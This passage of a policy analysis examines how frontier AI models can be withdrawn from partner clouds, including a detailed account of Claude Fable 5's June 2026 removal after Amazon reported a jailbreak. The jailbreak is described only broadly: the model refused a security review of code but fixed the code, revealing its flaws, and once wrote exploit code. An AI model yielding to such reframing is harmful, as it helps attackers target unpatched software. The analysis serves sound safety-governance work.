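A host loses its margin on the withdrawn model, but it is more likely than the developer to keep the customer because it can offer other companies' models. Azure, for instance, sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, among others. If a bank switches from Claude to Astra on Bedrock, Anthropic loses the bank's business while AWS keeps it. AWS can also serve the replacement on the same kind of hardware. A cloud that offers many models may therefore be more willing than a model's developer to stop serving that model.

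The host's own models can strengthen this incentive. Google would gain if Claude's customers moved to Gemini. Amazon has less to offer for now. It is scaling back several Nova models to concentrate on a new frontier model, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*. If the new model succeeds, Amazon will have more to gain from a rival's model leaving Bedrock.

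The clouds' equity stakes create an opposing incentive. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so a withdrawal that damaged Anthropic would reduce the value of their shares. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI in October 2025, and the companies still described it as a "major shareholder" in April 2026. As investors, the clouds also have an interest in preventing a catastrophe that could ruin the developer. Their stakes therefore give them reason to support a pause when the danger is clear, but also to doubt ambiguous evidence of danger.

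The April 2026 amendment shifted the cost of removing OpenAI's models from Azure towards Microsoft. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell the models and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales. If Azure sells $100 million of access to a model and Microsoft used to pass on 20 per cent, removing the model before the amendment would have cost OpenAI $20 million and Microsoft $80 million, less the cost of running it. Microsoft would now bear the whole loss, with no direct cost to OpenAI.

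OpenAI should therefore find it easier to ask for a removal, while Microsoft has more reason to refuse and to question OpenAI's motives. If a model were removed from Azure but stayed on OpenAI's own API, some Azure customers would move there and pay OpenAI instead. Microsoft might reasonably wonder whether a safety warning that applied only to Azure was an attempt to take its customers. A request would be far more persuasive if OpenAI first stopped offering the model on its own API, because it would then lose sales too.

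If OpenAI withdrew a model everywhere, Microsoft would lose its own sales on Azure, and lower sales at OpenAI would also reduce OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, at least for a while. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. If OpenAI would reach the cap before 2030 anyway, a short withdrawal would only delay some of the payments. If not, Microsoft would lose part of the money permanently.

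## How Claude Fable 5 was removed from every cloud in June 2026

In June 2026, Amazon, which sells Claude on Bedrock and has invested in Anthropic, gave the US government a report that led to the removal of Claude Fable 5 from every cloud, including Amazon's own, about a day later. This is the only large case on record of a frontier model leaving all its partner clouds at once. Access returned after 19 days.

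Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, and AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and GitHub Copilot offered it the same day. Customers lost access less than four days later. AWS lists 9 June 2027 as the model's earliest possible retirement date, and Google Cloud lists 8 June 2027.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards through prompting. Amazon called administration officials about it on Thursday night, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies, which Axios doesn't name, also called officials that evening or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself.

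| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Who gives this account |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon tells officials about the jailbreak | People familiar with the events |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model | An administration official |
| 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | An Anthropic source |
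| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export control directive | Anthropic |
| 9:26 pm | AWS posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | Two websites that copy service notices |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Press reports |

The accounts of Friday morning conflict. The official described hours of talks before the government acted. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had told the company about a national security threat before the 90-minute deadline. Both accounts could be true if officials pressed Anthropic to pull the model without explaining why. Anthropic let the deadline pass at 2:30 pm, and Fable 5 was still on sale when the directive arrived almost three hours later.

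The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from accessing either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

### What the clouds told their customers

AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "for all users in all regions". Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) and IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduce this notice with the same timestamp. Because Anthropic named both models, AWS also removed Mythos 5, the less restricted version.

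GitHub (2026) added a note dated 12 June to its Fable 5 launch announcement, saying it had suspended the model across all Copilot products that day. Its other Claude models stayed available.

Google and Microsoft left much less of a record. Google Cloud's release notes list the launch but not the removal or the return, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a notice for Foundry. The best evidence that both channels closed is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in which the company promised on 30 June to re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry. Anthropic could have ended access in Foundry without Microsoft's help, while Google presumably stopped its copies itself. An outsider would need a Google customer's logs to find out the hour it did so.

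Resale gateways lost the model too. Netlify, a web hosting company with its own gateway, reported at 4:25 am on Saturday that requests for Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Two days later, Netlify marked the incident as resolved, although the model was still unavailable. AWS also closed its incident while Fable 5 was off. On 15 June, it told customers that both models remained unavailable in all regions and that it was "resolving this Health event" (Pingoru, 2026). Customers who read only the status labels could have concluded that Fable 5 was back two weeks before it was.

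### Why an order about foreign nationals ended access for everyone

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A company can block requests from a particular country, and Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from within China, but a user's location doesn't reveal their nationality. Anthropic could not reliably tell a French engineer in Boston from an American at the next desk, and the order applied only to the French engineer.

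Excluding foreign nationals was even harder on the partner clouds. If a bank uses Claude through Bedrock, AWS knows which account pays, but it doesn't normally know which employee typed a question or what that employee's nationality is. A gateway adds customers whom neither AWS nor Anthropic has dealt with. *Total Recall*, a commentary by Forrester analysts, argues that Anthropic could have avoided a full suspension only if it and its customers had been able to exclude foreign nationals. It also argues that holding the companies that host or resell the model, and those companies' customers, to the same rule would be harder.

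The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for every tool through which foreign employees might reach the two models, and to check whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer intervened.

With more time, Anthropic might have been able to keep a few customers connected. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on everyone else. It could do this because Mythos 5 had a short list of vetted customers. Anthropic had no such list for Fable 5, which it sold to the public. Cutting off every user of a widely sold model is easier than cutting off only some, because a partial cutoff requires information about users that the developer and the host may never have collected.

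### Whether Fable 5 was dangerous

Anthropic disputed the finding the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic wrote that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

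Anthropic distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and nobody had found one. Anthropic expected people to keep finding narrow jailbreaks in every company's models. It argued that if each one justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models.

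Anthropic's later account added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If that is right, an attacker could have gotten the same help from weaker models. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and outsiders can't easily repeat it because Amazon's report doesn't appear to be public.

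Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, since the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. According to Forrester, she said Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but would fix the same code, though the fix still took several steps and manual work. Programmers need this kind of help to repair their software, but a repair also reveals where the flaw was, which can help an attacker target copies that other people haven't yet repaired.

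David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei during a call that he was making a bad decision, according to reporting that Nolan cites.

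In response to Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, one official told Axios that the government didn't regard those models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, the bugs in Amazon's report mattered less than what the same technique might extract from a much stronger model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Settling this central disagreement would take tests of the technique on harder tasks, and neither the companies nor the government has published any.

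Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic denied that the White House had raised Chinese access in their talks.

Some critics objected mainly to the way the government had acted. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage developers from being open with the government. *Total Recall* focuses more on customers, who had learned that a model could disappear for reasons unrelated to their contracts. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that discloses a tie to Amazon's board, questions whether such interventions are wise and argues that any government that intervenes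 should follow a predictable process.

The public evidence on the finding favours Anthropic, though most of it reached the public through Anthropic. The one outside expert known to have read the report agreed with the company, and the government lifted its controls after Anthropic added a filter for this technique. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre examined the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extremely strong. That opinion is hard to reconcile with the same department's emergency order.

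### How access came back

By Anthropic's own measurement, its new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return to its own services on 1 July and to the partner clouds "as quickly as possible".

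Fable 5 returned to Bedrock with almost no delay. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, sent it a harmless question through Bedrock at 2:50 am Eastern time on 1 July and got an answer, according to the company's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot the same day, in a post that TraeAI (2026) reproduces. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports only that access through Google Cloud and Foundry returned soon after Anthropic's own, and neither cloud appears to have published an exact date.

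At first, Fable 5 was back on Bedrock by some routes but not others. Classmethod's question succeeded with the model name that routes requests within the United States but got errors with the name for worldwide routing. A newer set of addresses, which AWS had recommended at launch, returned an error saying the model did not exist. A tester who tried only the newer addresses would have reported that Fable 5 was still suspended.

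Classmethod also found Fable 5 listed in five AWS regions, up from two before the suspension. The model's quick return suggests that AWS kept its copies of the weights or had new ones ready, and it may have ended up with more copies than before. Holding copies was consistent with the order, which concerned access to the model.

The dispute over Fable 5 evidently didn't deter Microsoft from expanding its business in Anthropic's other models. On 29 June, with Fable 5 still suspended, Microsoft announced that Claude in Foundry had become generally available, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

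Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. The scale would score a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests are right. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately, but it doesn't commit to suspending the model on its own service or anywhere else.

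### How much the case shows about a withdrawal

AWS announced the removal four hours and five minutes after Anthropic received the directive. Anthropic can't have asked AWS to comply before receiving it, so AWS probably needed no more than about four hours and may have needed far less. This happened on a Friday evening, which is some evidence that a developer can reach the right engineers outside office hours. But Amazon had raised the alarm itself the night before, so its staff may have been unusually well prepared.

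Deciding to remove the model took at least as long as shutting it down. Officials gave Anthropic the 90-minute deadline at 1 pm, and more than four hours later the company still hadn't agreed to remove it. The directive ended the argument, but there may be no directive if a developer's own testers find something alarming, and the company could then argue about what to do for days.

The order also made it easier for cloud providers to stop offering the model. AWS could tell customers that it was acting on the developer's request and supporting compliance with a government directive, and few customers could expect it to refuse. Forrester's analysts note that the model was so new that most businesses had built little on it. A developer that withdrew a year-old model on its own judgement would be asking hosts to break many more products.

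The hosts also had no clear reason to resist. None of the three clouds is known to have objected, or to have had a licence to Claude like the one Microsoft has to OpenAI's models. It is unclear from this case whether Microsoft would switch off an OpenAI model as readily, or whether a host would delete weights that it might soon be allowed to use again.

Anthropic's refusal to remove the model when first asked is harder to interpret. Critics can argue that Anthropic put its product first, since the government had warned it and it could have suspended the model on its own service. A pause of a day or two while it studied the report would have been far less disruptive than the 19 days that followed. In Anthropic's defence, a promise to stop dangerous models doesn't cover every model that someone calls dangerous, and according to its source, officials gave no details of the threat. A developer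 that gave in to every such demand could end up withdrawing models for political reasons, and Anthropic was in court with the same administration at the time. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would act on a danger that it believed in. It does suggest that if Anthropic finds an outside warning unconvincing, customers should expect it to keep the model in service until someone compels it to stop.

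### Amazon as host, investor and source of the report

Amazon's motives are unclear. It stood to lose money as an investor in Anthropic and as a seller of Fable 5, which makes it less likely that it invented or exaggerated the problem for profit. But Amazon also develops models that compete with Claude, and it had reason to help officials because it sells cloud services to the government. It may not have started the process. According to Nolan, a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

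AWS apparently kept selling Fable 5 on Bedrock for about a day after Amazon had reported a threat to national security, so a host's knowledge of a possible danger was not enough to make it stop serving the model. According to the notice to customers, the model was removed at Anthropic's request. Perhaps Amazon's contract with Anthropic didn't let it act alone, or perhaps it saw little point in removing the model while Google and Microsoft still offered it. Amazon may also have considered the finding less urgent than the officials did.

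A host that tests models can help get dangerous ones withdrawn, because it has skilled researchers and can go to the authorities if the developer ignores it. Anthropic could also watch for misuse of Fable 5 on Bedrock, because AWS departed from its usual practice and required customers to let it share their prompts with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted to keep 30 days of data for this purpose. In the pathogen example, either company might then spot the customer asking for help.

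The arrangement works less well if the developer can't trust the host's motives. It isn't clear whether Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before it called the government. On 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the directive, which suggests that it was still working out what officials had seen. A developer may give a host that sells competing models less opportunity to test its next model if it fears that the host will report a flaw to the government and that it will first learn of the flaw from a government order. A shared severity scale could make such disputes easier to resolve, but if the companies did the scoring, Amazon would be judging a competitor's model and Anthropic would be judging its own.

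## Who can force a developer or a cloud to stop

If a developer refuses to withdraw a dangerous model, or a host refuses to switch off its copies, someone else has to force them. Most of the powers to do so apply to the developer. That is a problem on Amazon Bedrock, Google's platform, and Azure for OpenAI's models, where the cloud provider controls whether the model keeps running.

| Who acts | Against whom | What they can obtain | How fast | What follows a refusal |
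|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer, under its contract | The host | Damages, or a court order to stop | Days for an emergency order, often years for damages | Contempt of court |
| Consumer-protection agencies | Whichever company misled customers | An order to stop the deception, sometimes money | Usually months or years | Penalties for breaching the order |
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | The developer | A civil penalty | As long as a lawsuit takes | Up to $1 million per violation |
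| Two attorneys general, under agreements with OpenAI | OpenAI | Enforcement of its safety committee's powers | As long as a lawsuit takes, though the committee itself can act at once | No stated penalty |
| The European Commission | The "provider", usually the developer | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | Possibly days in an emergency | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
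| The US Commerce Department | Developer, host or both | A ban on access by foreign nationals | Hours | Civil and criminal penalties |

### A developer that sues its host

If AWS's contract with Anthropic obliges it to stop serving Fable 5 on request and AWS refuses, Anthropic can sue for damages, a court order to stop, or both.

Damages would achieve little. They would compensate Anthropic only for its own losses, which may be very small, since it presumably earns money from the requests AWS serves. The people a pathogen might kill are not parties to the contract, so the danger to them would not increase the award. AWS could also decide to keep the model on sale and pay damages in a few years.

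An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, would be much more useful. A US federal court can grant a temporary one within days, sometimes hours, before it decides the case. The developer must show that it will probably win and that without the injunction it would suffer harm that money can't repair. The court also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. If a company disobeys, a judge can fine it every day until it complies.

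The danger of a pathogen is a strong public-interest argument, but the company that sues normally has to show irreparable harm to itself. Anthropic could argue that its reputation would not survive an attack. AWS could reply that its own filters were adequate and that thousands of businesses depended on the model. The judge would then have a few days to assess a disputed biology test result, which Anthropic might be reluctant to describe fully even to the court.

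Once a developer has validly ended the host's licence, a host that keeps running the weights does so without permission, so the developer could also sue it for misuse of trade secrets or copyright infringement. The copyright claim is less certain, because US copyright protects human authorship and an automated process produces the weights. OpenAI would struggle to bring any of these claims against Microsoft, because the published terms of Microsoft's licence include no right of recall.

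A developer has even less chance of stopping a copy that the US government uses. Under federal law, when a contractor uses a copyrighted work for the government with the government's consent, the copyright owner can claim only money. Anthropic therefore could not use copyright to get Claude switched off on a military network.

The public usually can't enforce these contracts. A contract gives rights to the companies that sign it, and to outsiders only if those companies meant to benefit them directly. Commercial contracts often rule out rights for outsiders. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock can sue under its own agreement with AWS, but it is more likely to complain that the model stopped than that it kept running. The victims of an attack could sue the developer or the host for negligence, but a withdrawal would then come too late to help them.

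### Penalties for breaking a published promise

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against a developer or a cloud whose own statements deceive customers. The FTC must show that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. A promise to remove a model from every cloud within 24 hours of a failed test could meet this standard if banks had chosen the model because of that promise. Anthropic's promise to "strongly consider" a pause would be a poor basis for a case, because Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it.

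Breaking a promise isn't by itself deception, so the FTC would have a better case if the company had never meant to keep the promise, or had gone on advertising it after deciding to abandon it. Even if the FTC won, the model might stay in service. The usual order forbids the deception, so the company could comply by deleting the promise from its website and leaving the model on sale. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaches the order.

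California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and the state's attorney general enforces it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The California Legislature's bill analysis lists a developer's failure to comply with its own framework among the violations, each of which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A safety promise is therefore enforceable if the developer has put it in the framework.

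The penalty is small for a company like Anthropic, whose revenue in May 2026 was running at about $1 million every 11 minutes. It would deter more if a court counted each day of service as a separate violation. The law applies to developers, so it gives California no power over AWS when AWS serves Anthropic's model. The law may be more useful for uncovering a broken promise than for punishing one. According to ZwillGen, another law firm, developers can't prohibit covered employees from reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a danger to public health or safety. An employee whose managers had ignored the pathogen finding could therefore go to the attorney general.

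A developer can also keep a promise out of the framework that SB 53 enforces. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from its *Preparedness Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, reports that the new document leaves out the commitment to halt development of a Critical model. If so, OpenAI could continue developing such a model without breaching the framework that exposes it to penalties. California might still have a case if OpenAI had made false statements about what it was doing, but that would be harder to prove.

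In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project made the first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53. It said OpenAI had done so by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and argued that if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release (Fortune, 2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, change it when necessary, and not violate it or lie about it. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The model was already on sale, and a penalty would not have removed it.

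New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been much closer to a duty to stop, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it and made the law resemble SB 53. The penalties are somewhat higher than SB 53's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 still needs to be checked for whether breaking a framework is itself a violation and whether a court can order a company to stop serving a model as well as to pay a penalty.

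### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI is also bound by promises it made to California and Delaware in October 2025, when it needed both states' attorneys general not to object to its reorganisation. A nonprofit controls OpenAI's business, which is now a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders). Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

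The memorandum supports this power by requiring the business to sign a contract with the nonprofit that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. On these subjects, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

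The committee's power is clearest before a launch. It could forbid OpenAI to launch a model like GPT-6.1 Astra or to send the weights to Microsoft. Microsoft would then not have the model, though it might have a claim against OpenAI if OpenAI's contract required delivery.

The committee has much less power over a model that Microsoft already serves. "Halting the release" is an awkward way to describe withdrawing a model released months earlier, although the broader phrase "mitigation measures" could well cover it. More seriously, the committee's authority extends only to OpenAI and the affiliates it controls. Microsoft is a minority shareholder and not a party to the memorandum, which binds only its parties. The committee could order OpenAI to stop serving the model on its own API and to use every right it has against Microsoft. But if OpenAI has no contractual right to recall the model,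 the committee can't create one, and Microsoft may lawfully keep serving it.

If OpenAI ignored the committee, California could sue in the San Francisco Superior Court, which the memorandum names for disputes. The memorandum sets no penalty, so the state would probably ask the judge to order OpenAI to comply. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. But it can change the committee's authority with advance notice of material changes, and the memorandum doesn't explicitly require consent.

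Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no pushback, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models, according to Not For Private Gain. But the group found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff to oversee the business. OpenAI also hasn't published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell whether, for example, the committee must approve a new contract with a cloud provider.

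### The European Union's power to recall a model

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has the clearest legal power to remove a model from sale. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, it can request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where necessary and appropriate. Ignoring the request can lead to a fine.

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems, the products built around models. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from the businesses that use it or disabling it. If the same definitions apply to models, the Commission would need to ask for a recall to be sure of cutting off a bank that already uses the model.

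Under the EU AI Act, a model's provider is normally the company that developed it and put it on the EU market. A cloud that sells the model doesn't usually become its provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a law firm's summary of guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, explains that supplying a model through a cloud service counts as placing it on the market, and that the developer remains the provider when another company hosts the model. On this reading, Anthropic is the provider of Claude on Bedrock. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

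A company that significantly modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the guidelines, a modification is presumed significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model. Fine-tuning normally uses far less, so fine-tuning alone would probably not make Microsoft the provider of Raptor mini or Goldeneye.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can order Anthropic to recall Claude, but that power doesn't let it order AWS to switch Claude off. If AWS refused Anthropic's request to do so, the Commission would have to consider fining Anthropic for AWS's refusal. It can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct, and Anthropic could reply that it had asked AWS to stop and could do no more. The Commission might answer that signing a contract without a right of recall was itself negligent. The European regulation think tank CERRE (2025)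 argues that the Act assumes a mostly linear chain from model to system to user, and that platforms hosting many models don't fit it well.

In practice, AWS would probably comply with an EU recall, because its customer agreement lets it stop a service at short notice to obey the law. It might also prefer not to test whether other EU rules apply to it. The recall would cover only the EU, so the same model could remain on sale in the United States.

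**How quickly the Commission can act.** The Commission normally takes milder steps before a recall. Its AI Office prefers to start by discussing compliance with the provider, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can then demand information and evaluate the model. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but not before a recall.

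The European Commission can act faster under procedural rules that entered into force on 10 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures, such as preventing a model from being made available on the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety. The Commission also needs a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the AI Act. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so leaving a model on sale that helps people make pathogens would probably meet that test.

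These interim measures have not been seriously tested. A provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the AI Act doesn't contain, since the Act only required it to set out detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. A court might reject this argument, but a developer that wanted to keep its model on sale would have good reason to make it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission must first give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. For a company with a turnover of $47 billion, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion, nearly four times the $370 million of revenue that Anthropic would lose in the earlier example of a 19-day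 pause. The threat of a fine could therefore make withdrawal the cheaper choice. For a fast-growing company, the maximum would be lower relative to current turnover, because it is based on the previous year's.

The Commission can also demand access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, which could help it verify a withdrawal. But it must send this demand to the provider. For a model on Bedrock, Anthropic would need AWS's help to give the Commission access.

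The Commission began using its powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some of the requests concerned the security and monitoring of advanced models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

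*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their incidents. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers were urging EU leaders to have the law fully enforced, including through fines and removal from the market. The Commission isn't known to have recalled a model. Its pace so far suggests that it would hesitate to recall one because of a developer's disputed test result, though it might move much faster if the developer itself reported the danger.

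### Export controls as a way to withdraw a model

In June 2026, a US government order forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models within hours. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Export controls are rules on sending sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. They can also cover a "deemed export", in which a foreign national receives controlled technology inside the United States.

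Greenberg Traurig doesn't name the statute behind the order. The Commerce Department's usual authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which applies to anyone who exports a controlled item, so the department could probably have written to Amazon and Google as well as to Anthropic. A deliberate violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. A company's managers have far more to fear from these penalties than from anything in SB 53.

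The government's authority to use export controls this way is open to dispute. A customer who uses Claude through an API never receives the weights, and Commerce has in the past treated remote use of software differently from sending a copy. Anthropic could therefore argue that serving Fable 5 to a customer in France exports nothing the law controls. The government could reply that an answer containing a working cyberattack is itself sensitive technology. Anthropic also complained that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. It would have had difficulty getting a court to review that complaint because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies, though constitutional claims remain possible.

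Export controls are a poor substitute for an ordinary power to recall a model, though supporters of the June order can point out that the government had no such power and believed it faced an urgent threat. The government can use export controls without publishing a standard of danger or giving the company a hearing, which makes it easier to punish a developer for political reasons. The controls also restrict access by nationality, although an American can use a model to make a pathogen as easily as anyone else. If developers and clouds learn to check nationality, an order like the one in June could leave a dangerous model running for millions of Americans.

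### SB 1047 and the White House accord

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability for the largest AI models. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it focused on the most expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, turned SB 53 into a transparency law the following year.

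SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and to describe in advance when they would do so. A full shutdown meant no longer training a model or running any copy or derived model that the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power would have had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models that the customer controlled.

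The bill would have worked well for Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic controls that service, so Anthropic would have needed a way to stop it, and AWS would have needed a way to cut off the machines. The bill might have imposed neither duty for Claude on Bedrock, because Anthropic doesn't control those copies in practice and AWS runs them itself instead of renting the machines to Anthropic. California could have argued that Anthropic controlled the copies through its contract, but the bill didn't clearly settle the point. A new law could close this gap by requiring whoever operates a copy to be able to stop it.

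The White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates no legal duty to pause or withdraw a model. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon, which can shut down many of the copies that a developer can't stop alone, did not sign. A company that falsely advertised its compliance might face a deception claim under existing consumer-protection laws, not under the accord itself.

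## Terms and technical measures that would secure a withdrawal

A developer has the most influence over a host before handing over the weights. O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed in 2023 that developers use this influence to make partners with access to the weights comply with any decision to restrict or remove a model. They did not draft the contract terms. The main choices are what the contract requires the host to do and whether the developer also keeps some technical control in case the host refuses.

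### Terms for the hosting contract

The contract should require the host to stop the model when a named officer of the developer sends a signed notice that the model has met a condition in the contract, and to contest the notice only afterwards. One condition could be a failed test for biological weapons capability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest another, which is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers need continuous logging and monitoring to support such thresholds.

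The host will object that a developer could invent a danger to win back customers. The contract could guard against this by requiring the developer to stop the model on its own service at the same time and to give its evidence to an independent reviewer within, say, seven days. If the reviewer found that the condition had not been met, the host could resume service and claim compensation. Because the evidence would go to the reviewer, the developer would not have to send details about pathogens to the host's lawyers.

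The contract could set a time limit for the host to refuse all new requests. Four hours seems reasonable, since AWS probably needed no longer than that to remove Fable 5 in June 2026. The host may object that some work is dangerous to interrupt, so the contract could allow more time before cutting off listed customers, such as emergency services.

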